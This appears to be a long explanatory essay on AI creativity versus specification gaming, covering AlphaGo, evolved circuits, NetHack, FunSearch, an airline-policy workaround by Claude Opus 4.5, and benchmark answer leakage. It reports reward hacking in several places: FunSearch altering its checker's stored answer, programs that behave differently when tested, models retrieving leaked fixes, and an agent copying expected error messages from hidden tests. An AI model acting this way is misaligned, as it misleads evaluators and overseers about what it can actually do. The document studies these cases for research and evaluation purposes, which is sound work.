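Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks animal-like insight but is still responsible for transformational creativity, the kind that changes the rules. Halina, following Boden, means the rules of a way of thinking that a social group shares. AlphaGo was only exploring relative to the rules of Go, all of which it obeyed, but it did change how Go players think. On Halina's reading, though, the transformation took place largely among the players. AlphaGo Zero's play was never based on the traditional beliefs about how to play well, so it had none to overturn.

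Halina gives examples besides Move 37. AlphaGo often left a joseki before professionals would have considered it finished, and played elsewhere to its advantage. It also crawled repeatedly along the second line, known in a Go proverb as "the route to defeat". Repeated successes like these are better evidence of creative ability than any single move, for the reason Pearson and colleagues gave when they proposed replacing intention with consistency. But they don't show that AlphaGo could have had a good idea about anything other than Go.

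### What professionals did next

By October 2017, professional Go players were trying out one of AlphaGo's favourite openings in tournaments, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017). The opening, an early invasion of the corner at the three-three point, wasn't yet bringing them consistent wins, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow it up.

The longer-term effect was larger. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game, and measured quality and novelty separately.

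To measure quality, the researchers had KataGo choose its own move in every position and compared its estimated chance of winning with that of the human's move. If KataGo's move has an estimated 55% chance of winning and the human's has 52%, the human's move scores 100 − 3 = 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before, and subtracted its move number from 60. A game scores 50 if that move is move 10, and 40 if it is move 20.

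Quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been falling, as expected when each year's games add to the stock of known sequences, but it jumped at about the same time.

The study's regression compares moves made before and after superhuman Go programs appeared, adjusting for the player and the move number. Before, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which reduced the gap to roughly 0.09. Novel moves still weren't better than familiar ones on average, but they were no longer much of a handicap.

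Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the database, so players could hardly have memorised the right answer, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
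- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the database, dated just before the programs appeared, so that a copied computer sequence would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't show that new ideas caused the improvement, as Shin and colleagues acknowledge. Strong programs became available to the whole profession at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar players without them. The tests also used KataGo to judge quality, which may favour players who have picked up a computer-like style. KataGo's developer suspects that players benefited mainly from ordinary practice with fast, reliable feedback on mistakes, and less from new openings. New ideas and better practice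 may both have contributed.

### How the experts changed their minds

Lee had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities. In a statement published by Google DeepMind, he says this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Go made such a change of mind unusually easy. The whole game was recorded, so anyone could replay the move and try alternatives. AlphaGo won the same day, which gave people a reason to look at the move again. A win after 211 moves can't prove that any one of them was good, and if AlphaGo had lost, people might have remembered Move 37 as the mistake it first appeared to be. Stronger programs later let anyone with a computer check the move. Professionals could also try AlphaGo's ideas in their own games at little risk, even before they could explain them.

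The experts' first judgment of the move also did no harm, because none of them could act on it. Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player who sat opposite Lee, played each move the program selected. If his job had included correcting the program's obvious errors, Move 37 would have counted as one, given what Go players believed at the time.

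## Solutions that designers had not ruled out

People could not predict AlphaGo's moves, but they knew the moves would be legal because the rules of Go state exactly where a player may put a stone. Engineering problems rarely come with such complete rules. A designer writes down a goal and some constraints, but leaves out many more because no sensible engineer would break them. This works well enough when an engineer solves the problem, but a search program only has to satisfy what the designer wrote down. A designer who assumes that the program won't come up with anything new has little reason to look for the missing constraints, and may learn of one only when a solution breaks it.

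### A circuit that relied on more than its wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. Such an algorithm scores a population of random designs, makes a new generation by copying and recombining the better ones with small random changes, and repeats.

The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections could be changed by software. Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete design. The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds,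 and many people thought the task was impossible.

Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst to give a reading, and the score was

score = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit thus scored well if its average output differed between the tones. When Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ both to 1, small measurement effects gave some credit to circuits that merely passed the input through, and the search got stuck on these useless designs. Thompson therefore chose constants that gave them a score of zero.

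After 220 generations, the best circuit still did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,550 it produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100 it switched cleanly between the two voltages.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first traced the wiring to see which cells had a path to the output. A program then froze cells one at a time, keeping a cell frozen if the circuit performed just as well without it. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Deleting the disconnected cells to tidy up the design would have broken the circuit.

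The score measured performance on one patch of one chip at laboratory temperature, and the circuit suited those conditions. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that occurred during the experiment, but not outside it. On a different patch of the same chip, the best design lost about 7% of its score. Digital engineers normally avoid this problem by using cells only as ideal logic gates, so that a design works on any chip of the same type. The proposed remedy would leave designs without that restriction but score each one on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

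### An oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a later experiment in which the goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, at 25 kHz. Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. Layzell supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them, but no capacitors. For signals above 60 Hz, the score was

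score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, and f is the average of 20 frequency samples taken over two milliseconds. The lowest and highest of those samples are f_min and f_max. The second term is largest for a steady signal at the target frequency. The first term rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so without it the search would have had nothing to build on.

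Layzell set a limit of 60 Hz, below which only the term *a* counted, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not be mistaken for an oscillation. This guarded against one signal from outside the circuit, but not against signals from the computers in the room.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and the resulting signal happened to be stable enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with very high resistance. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

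Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when a person unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because they used it as a path to ground.

The radios were false positives as oscillators, since they scored well but were useless for the job. Bird and Layzell still valued them as devices that had constructed a new sensor for themselves. They knew of only one earlier example, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. A laboratory looking for new kinds of sensor could have counted the same circuit as a success.

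### Collecting the stories

Stories like this tend to change as people repeat them. *Superintelligence Now!*, a popular retelling from How We Get To Next, says the radio produced a reliable sine wave nearly indistinguishable from an engineer's, which contradicts what the oscilloscope showed.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolution finding solutions that researchers had not expected, chosen from 90 submissions requested through the field's mailing lists. As far as Lehman and colleagues knew, it was the first published collection of its kind, although Bird and Layzell had already concluded that evolution on real hardware could exploit any physical property that affects a circuit. Researchers had usually treated such results as a nuisance, fixing the bug and rerunning the experiment, so few were published.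 Lehman and colleagues argue that the surprises are routine and worth studying, and say that evolution can meet the standard definition of creativity without foresight or intention.

One case is especially relevant to anyone who tests AI systems. Researchers studying small self-copying programs wanted to prevent mutations that sped up copying, so they tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the inputs used in the test, and to copy quickly outside it.

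In August 2026 Dharna and colleagues published a sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, which extends the collection to reinforcement learning, language models and automated science. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 newly documented and ten from interviews, papers and blog posts. The team put out a public call, approached researchers they thought had a story, and sometimes followed up for details. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, because they wanted surprises that came up in research with other aims.

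### Three cases from the sequel

The first involves NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a system to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Reaching her requires fighting, planning and staying alive, and earlier methods had often failed. The new system succeeded 40% of the time, which seemed like a breakthrough until the researchers watched it play.

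The agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called the yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. The success check only tested whether an Oracle symbol was next to the player, so it recorded a win. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly, guided by a language model's judgments of what counts as progress.

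The second case comes from fusion research, where machines called tokamaks hold very hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a tokamak, and it held the plasma stable for two seconds, which some of the physicists had thought impossible. But it did this partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher, recalled that the physicists agreed it was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. The team retrained the controller without those coils, and it still learned to control the plasma.

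The third case turned out better. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. It combined virtual lasers, crystals and beam splitters at random, calculated the resulting quantum state, and saved useful arrangements to build on in later designs.

Krenn gave the program enough resources to make two pairs of photons. Each pair could be entangled in three dimensions, which means roughly that both photons are red, both are green or both are blue. Two pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn thought nine dimensions was the limit. A week later the program had found a state with ten dimensions.

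Krenn and his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, spent several days working out why. Krenn had expected each of the two crystals to produce one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal or the second produced all the photons, and the two possibilities existed in superposition. The photons' crystal of origin had therefore become another property that could be entangled. The physicist Leonard Mandel had used the underlying technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn hadn't known about it, and no one had connected it with this kind of entanglement. The idea was therefore partly a rediscovery and partly new. It later led Krenn's group to a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, and other groups have confirmed some of the resulting predictions experimentally.

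The NetHack and photon results looked similar at first, since each system had apparently done something its designers thought very hard or impossible. The researchers could tell the discovery from the trick only by looking at how each system had done it. Krenn had assumed the limit of nine dimensions but had not written it into the program as an error check. If he had, he would probably never have seen the result.

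### How the same search finds both

Dharna and colleagues describe two kinds of specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its designer didn't want. In one, the score is wrong, as when a boat-racing game gave more points for circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets than for finishing the race. In the other, the score is reasonable but the environment allows a shortcut that nobody thought to block. The two kinds overlap because a designer can often fix the same behaviour by either penalising it or making it impossible.

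The hospital pharmacy's delivery vans make a simple example. Suppose that the pharmacists ask a program to minimise the number of weekly trips, and don't mention that refrigerated medicines must not spend more than 30 minutes in a warm van. The program can choose from four plans:

| Plan | Trips per week | Time refrigerated medicines spend in a warm van |
|---|---|---|
| Current loading order | 50 | 20 minutes |
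| Pack the boxes by size | 46 | 25 minutes |
| Merge two delivery routes | 42 | 20 minutes |
| Load the refrigerated boxes first | 40 | 80 minutes |

If plans are scored only on trips, the last plan scores best, but the medicines spoil. If the pharmacists add the 30-minute limit, the same program, searching the same list of plans, selects the one that merges the routes. That plan saves eight trips a week and may not have occurred to anyone either. In general, the search returns the plan x with the best score S(x), while the designer wants the best-scoring plan that also keeps some other quantity c(x) within a limit. If the same plan meets both descriptions, nobody notices that the limit is missing.

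A weaker program might have considered only the first two plans. It would have packed the boxes by size with or without the limit, so the pharmacists could have used it for years without learning that their instructions were incomplete. If they then replaced it with a better program, the medicines would start to spoil even though nobody had changed the instructions. The NetHack checker had also worked well enough until there was a better explorer.

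The same system can make a real discovery and also tamper with its own test. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. But Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also found the answer used for checking in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier.

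### Whether this is only the designer's oversight

A sceptic could say that "creative" here means only that the designer overlooked part of the search space. Every circuit Thompson's algorithm could produce was one of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings of 1,800 bits, and the algorithm only picked one. On this view, we can learn something about Thompson from the surprise, but nothing about the algorithm.

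Lehman and colleagues accept that surprise is subjective, and define it as a result that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. But they point out that nobody can know what many programs will do without running them, so even a careful designer could not have foreseen everything. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event predictable once it has happened. For example, the risk of a radio appearing in a room full of computers seems obvious to someone who has just read about a case of it.

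Another problem with the objection is that it would also apply to people. The rules of high jumping allowed Fosbury's backward jump long before anyone tried it, and nobody thinks less of him because other jumpers had overlooked it. Finding a good design among 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possibilities is what Boden calls exploratory creativity.

The objection is stronger when surprise is the only evidence. The NetHack trick was new and unexpected, but it was useless for reaching the Oracle, so judged by the task it was a false positive. It was also an effective way to get a high score, which satisfies Livingston's version of the definition because that version doesn't require the end to be good. People may reasonably disagree about whether to call the trick creative, but the designer has the same practical problem either way, because the trouble comes from the overlooked part of the search space.

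### What anecdotes can't show

Neither collection measures how often AI systems find such solutions. The editors picked the most striking stories, and the 2026 call was for ones where AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers often fix exploits without reporting them and may never notice others. Dharna and colleagues call surprising behaviour the rule and not the exception, but their evidence can't support that claim.

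The collections do show that the problem isn't limited to one kind of algorithm. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly, and some became tall towers that scored well by falling over. Reinforcement learning later produced similar bodies in a different simulator. One well-documented case may be enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort, but a designer needs an estimate of how likely the problem is to justify one that takes a lot.

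### Constraints and their cost

Designers usually fix each exploit as they find it, but others may remain. When OpenAI trained teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers then enclosed the playing area. The seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls, both by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

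Ruling out unwanted solutions gets harder when the system has no fixed goal. Open-ended systems are meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, as biological evolution does. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish the designer's ideal objective from the explicit incentives that drive the search. Incentives in an ordinary system translate the objective directly, while those in an open-ended system are more like a guess about which conditions will lead to useful inventions. Biological evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, but human intelligence was one of many results, and it would have been hard to tell from the incentive which results needed ruling out.

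Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, turn this into a formal argument. They consider an observer whose predictions M_t rest on everything the system has produced up to time t, and let L measure the prediction error. For the system to count as producing novelty, there must always be some later product A_t* that the observer predicts worse than an earlier one A_t′:

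E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)], where t < t′ < t*

An observer who stops learning will therefore find the system's products increasingly hard to predict, and a safety test passed at the start becomes less informative as the system continues to run. Sheth and colleagues conclude that oversight, constraints and safety tests have to adapt as the system changes.

This conclusion is sensible, but the formal argument proves less than it seems to. Designers may be able to predict that a system won't break a particular rule even when they can't predict what it will produce, as AlphaGo's surprising but legal moves show. If they can state and enforce a limit, they can do so without restricting the system's inventiveness within that limit. The argument is more worrying for harms that nobody has thought of yet.

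Adding constraints can also prevent discoveries. Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between safety, novelty and speed. They recommend slower, less adventurous exploration for drug discovery, but would allow more risk in games and art. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may spread knowledge of how to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, so there may be little progress. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement between the two.

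These are arguments, not measurements, but there is some evidence of what is lost. Bird and Layzell say that constraining their circuits would have made them easier to understand but would have given up any advantage from unconventional designs. A simulated walking robot gives a clearer example. The standard version of the task ends a trial when the robot's body drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different ways of moving as possible. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move forward without its feet touching the ground. It fell over at once and learned to propel itself on its hips with its feet almost never touching the floor, a kind of solution that the usual rule had excluded.

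Restricting a search can help it find better solutions. FunSearch's developers noticed a symmetry in some of its best programs and limited the search to solutions that had it. With far fewer possibilities to explore, FunSearch soon found much better solutions, which led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the size of the largest cap sets. But the developers chose this restriction after studying what the freer search had produced.

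How much is lost by adding a constraint also depends on whether it rules out a harm or a method. The tokamak team ruled out a method when it took the extra coils away from the controller. A limit on mechanical strain would have been closer to what the physicists wanted, and might have allowed some gentler use of the same coils. But someone would first have had to work out how much strain the machine could safely take and how to measure that strain during training.

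## An airline agent whose solution was marked wrong

The NetHack agent received only a success signal, with no information about what its designers wanted. A language model can read its instructions, so it can find a route that the wording allows but the author didn't expect. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a case of this in a customer-service test. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, played an airline agent, and some customers wanted to change tickets that the airline's policy didn't let them change. The expected answer was to refuse. The model sometimes made the change anyway, through steps that the policy seemed to permit, and failed those tasks.

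### A test with one right answer

The test comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The first version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model plays the customer, working from a brief that the agent can't see. The agent reads the company's policy, talks to the customer, and uses software tools to search for flights and make, change or cancel bookings in a database. Anthropic used the second version, τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025.

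In the original version, the score for a task is

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database matches the one in the answer key, and the second is 1 only if the agent has told the customer everything on a list of required facts. If the correct answer is a refusal, the database must stay unchanged, so an agent that gets the customer a new flight they are happy with scores 0, the same as an agent that cancels the wrong booking.

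This method is fast and needs no human judges, but it works only if each task has exactly one acceptable outcome. Yao and colleagues tried to guarantee that by running an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, on the tasks, reading the transcripts, and rewording the customers' briefs until they saw no ambiguity. But trial runs can reveal only the solutions that the trial model finds, and even GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved only about 35% of the airline tasks. A stronger model may reach a second acceptable outcome that never came up in the trials.

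### Two routes around the rule

Three parts of the airline policy matter here, in the wording of 2024:

- **Changing flights.** Basic economy flights "cannot be modified". Customers can change other bookings if they keep the same origin, destination and trip type.
- **Changing cabin.** All bookings, "including basic economy", can change cabin "without changing the flights". The customer pays the difference in price.
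- **Cancelling.** Any customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. After that, economy and basic economy customers need travel insurance, which covers health and weather. Business customers can always cancel.

On the first route, the model upgraded the booking from basic economy to a higher cabin and then changed the flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* prints some of the model's reasoning about a customer who wanted to travel two days later. The model couldn't modify a basic economy booking, but it realised that it could change the cabin and then the flights. It added that this would cost more but was "a legitimate path within the policy".

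Each step matches a permission, but two phrases are ambiguous. "Without changing the flights" most naturally means that a customer can move to a better seat on the same plane. It could also be a condition on the whole request, so that a customer who wants different flights can't use the cabin rule at all. "Basic economy flights" could mean bookings that are in basic economy now or bookings that the airline sold as basic economy, and on the second reading an upgrade doesn't lift the ban. The solution is harder to justify if the agent then downgrades the booking again, an optional step that Anthropic also describes, because the customer would end up with a basic economy ticket for different flights, which the rule seems meant to prevent.

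On the second route, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted. Yao and colleagues use this route as an example of good service. A customer asks to change a basic economy flight, and the agent explains that this isn't possible but offers to cancel and rebook because the booking is less than 24 hours old. For older bookings, the route depends on the insurance. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety, the model argued that cancelling and rebooking is not a "modification". Even if that is true, it doesn't establish that the customer was entitled to cancel. One of Anthropic's examples is a customer rescheduling after a death in the family, and it isn't obvious that insurance for health and weather would cover this. The booking software doesn't check these conditions, so an agent can cancel a ticket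 that it has no right to cancel.

The upgrade route has some outside support. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, audited the original test for Amazon and published a corrected answer key. For one airline task, they say the rule is to upgrade a basic economy ticket to economy before changing it. In another, they have the agent upgrade a booking to business class so that the customer can cancel it. The auditors read the policy much as Claude did, though they were not defending its behaviour.

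The upgrade is a fairly modest example of creativity. It combines two familiar permissions to do something useful, which fits Boden's category of combinational creativity. It wasn't historically new, because human airline agents already do it, and a description of the trick may have been in the model's training data. But the test measured whether an agent could resolve a request within the policy, not whether its solution was novel. On the natural reading of the policy, the upgrade did resolve the request within it, so the failing mark was a false negative.

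### Scores before and after correction

Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline test and ran three of its models on both versions.

| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were 0.1 points apart on the original test and 10.4 points apart on the corrected one. Opus 4.1, an older model, went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead. The original scores are slightly uncertain, because a footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5 a score of 67.9%, which would put it about two points behind Sonnet 4.5.

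The loopholes don't explain all of this. Anthropic says it corrected several problems with the tasks and the grading, including the loopholes, but doesn't report how many points each correction was worth.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the other faults limited scores on the original airline tasks to about 70%, which is roughly what both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored. In one task, the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight, although the policy allows this compensation only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent that followed the policy would fail. Other keys named the wrong passengers, included charges for bags that should have been free, or accepted only one of several valid numbers of bags. The customers' briefs were also too vague in 31 of the 50 tasks. For example, a customer might offer to pay with "the credit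 card" while having two on file, when the answer key accepted only one of them.

Correcting these faults also changed the models' ranking. On the original test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 45.3%. On the version that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, followed by Sonnet 4 with 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking with 58.5%. Some of these gains probably came from the clearer briefs, which made the tasks easier as well as fairer.

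Anthropic had an interest in finding fault with a test that its new model did badly on, but others found faults too. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a "clean" version that keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. The makers of the test adopted fixes from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which they released on 18 March 2026, according to Barres, a co-author of τ²-bench.

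Other tests have had similar problems. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests how well models use the command line, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and one model's score rose by 12.1%. Anthropic found that the standard grading instructions for BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, caused some correct answers to be marked wrong. Regrading the same GPT-5 answers with different instructions raised their score from 70.1% to 72.9%.

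### Resourceful help or evasion

Anthropic published both interpretations of the upgrade. Its announcement calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and an example of the creative problem solving that customers had praised. It also acknowledges that in other contexts, finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking (specification gaming aimed at a training reward or a test score). The system card is more critical, describing a solution that complied with the policy but led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent", and a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

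The upgrade was an unusual reward hack because it lowered the model's score. Anthropic thinks the model seemed motivated by empathy, because it wrote "This is heartbreaking" while working on the bereaved customer's case. That remark is weak evidence of a motive, for the same reason that GPT-4's account of its rhyme scheme was weak evidence of understanding.

The purpose of the rule is also less obvious than the system card suggests. If the airline only wants people who change their flights to pay more, the upgrade serves that purpose, because the customer pays for a better cabin. But the airline may want people to pay for flexibility in advance. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $120 and an economy ticket costs $180, so flexibility costs $60 in advance. If the upgrade route is open, a traveller with a one in ten chance of needing to change can buy the cheap ticket and pay the $60 only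 if plans change, which costs $6 on average. An airline that allowed this openly might sell far fewer economy tickets. The policy gives no reason for the rule, so an agent would have to guess which purpose the airline had in mind.

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers the behaviour acceptable unless someone has told the model to follow the spirit of the rules. He says human agents have done the same for him in exactly this situation, and that an airline that dislikes the result can fix its rule. He also put the case to several models. Opus 4.5's answer treated it as difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while the answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 all favoured the airline.

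Anthropic then told the model explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one, and the behaviour stopped. The system card gives no figures, but the result suggests that the model had been acting on its reading of the policy rather than ignoring it. By contrast, explaining the purpose of the game to the NetHack agent could not have stopped it from hunting yellow molds.

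Anthropic advises companies to write policies that rule out the outcome they want to avoid, not only particular methods of reaching it. This is good advice, though a policy can define that outcome too broadly. A ban on every way of changing flights would also forbid cancelling and rebooking within 24 hours, which Yao and colleagues treat as good service.

### Telling an unexpected solution from a hack

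Most legitimate surprises differ from reward hacking in that the person who set the rule would accept the solution once told about it, and someone did tell them.

The person who set the rule has to accept the solution, because the person who benefits will nearly always approve. Mario Krenn's photon experiment passes this test, but the tokamak controller's first strategy fails it. Whether the airline agent's solution passes depends on why the airline has the rule, and its customer-service and pricing departments might disagree.

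Disclosure matters because it lets the rule-setter object. If the agent discloses an unacceptable plan, the airline can reject it in a short conversation, but if the agent acts silently, the airline may find out only when its revenue falls. For actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a ticket, the agent should disclose the plan before acting.

By this standard, the upgrade was only half disclosed. The policy requires the agent to describe any change and get the customer's explicit agreement, so a compliant agent would have told the customer. But nobody told the airline, and the test gave the agent little opportunity to do so. The policy let the agent transfer the customer to a human colleague only for requests it couldn't handle itself. A better test would let the agent ask a supervisor whether an unusual solution was acceptable, and give credit for asking.

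Such questions needn't be frequent. Cuadron and colleagues found that actions that change something, such as issuing a refund, rather than only look something up, made up just 14–18% of the steps in their tests, but mistakes in them accounted for most of the failures. When the researchers made Qwen3-Thinking get the customer's confirmation before each such action, its score on the corrected airline test rose from 58.0% to 68.7%. The customer was simulated, so this doesn't show how an airline's staff would respond, but an agent could also ask its questions about policy just before these actions.

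### Credit for answers that were looked up

A benchmark can also give a model too much credit. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. In this benchmark, models fix real bugs in public software. People have already fixed these bugs, so the answers are often online.

Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without showing it which ones had passed. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts. Usually the model found the corrected code on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. Sometimes it searched the project's stored history, which included later versions with the bug fixed.

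Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Composer 2.5 grew from 12.4 points to 19.

If 63% of the successes behind a score of 87.1% were retrieved, they contributed about 55 points. Sealing off the answers lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have fixed roughly three-quarters of those bugs without looking up the answers. Anthropic found something similar with Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, another test of web research. Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways and reran those questions with the leaked information removed. The model still answered eight correctly. A model that retrieves an answer might have been able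 to find it independently, but the retrieval is poor evidence that it could.

Jain also notes that the size of these effects depends on the instructions. Telling the model to work without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer. SWE-bench has since removed the later history from its test environments, but Cursor was using older copies.

Looking up a fix is sometimes acceptable. In a related test, a model couldn't reproduce a bug because its installed copy of the program was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. A company with a broken product would want its engineers to do that, but the makers of a problem-solving test would not accept it, because it changes what the score means. One agent, however, obtained the hidden test files and wrote in the exact error message they checked for, which would be unacceptable to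 both the company and the test makers.

The airline and coding tests both scored only the end state. The airline test compared databases, and the coding test checked whether the repaired program passed its tests. Neither score showed whether an unexpected method was good or bad. That evidence was in the transcripts, and reading them led Anthropic to raise its estimate of one model and Cursor to lower its estimate of another.

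### Following the wording or the purpose

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, asks them to weigh the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. On this approach, the wording of the airline's policy is evidence of what the airline wants, but other evidence can outweigh it. If the agent thought the airline wanted to stop all changes, it should refuse, even if it found a permitted sequence of steps. It could offer the upgrade if it thought the airline only wanted to be paid for changes.

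A developer could instead choose a stricter rule that a model must leave a task unfinished if completing it requires working around a restriction. The upgrade would probably count as a workaround, although someone could argue that it isn't one because both steps are permitted.

The stricter rule would make an agent easier to predict and would not rely on the agent's guess about an airline's pricing strategy. However, the agent would refuse some customers upgrades that the airline would have been happy to sell them. OpenAI's approach could help those customers, but only if the model guesses correctly what the airline wants. Under either approach, an airline could avoid the problem by stating in its policy whether customers may upgrade in order to change their flights.

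## Research ideas judged before and after testing

A research proposal is harder to judge than a change to an airline ticket because it describes work that nobody has done yet. An airline can decide whether a ticket change was acceptable by reading the transcript and considering the purpose of its policy. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and know the literature well enough to notice if someone has already published the idea. Since 2024, several experiments have measured how well people and AI systems judge proposals.

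### Scores before testing

The first large comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now-dated model from June 2024. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas. Twenty-four did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea.

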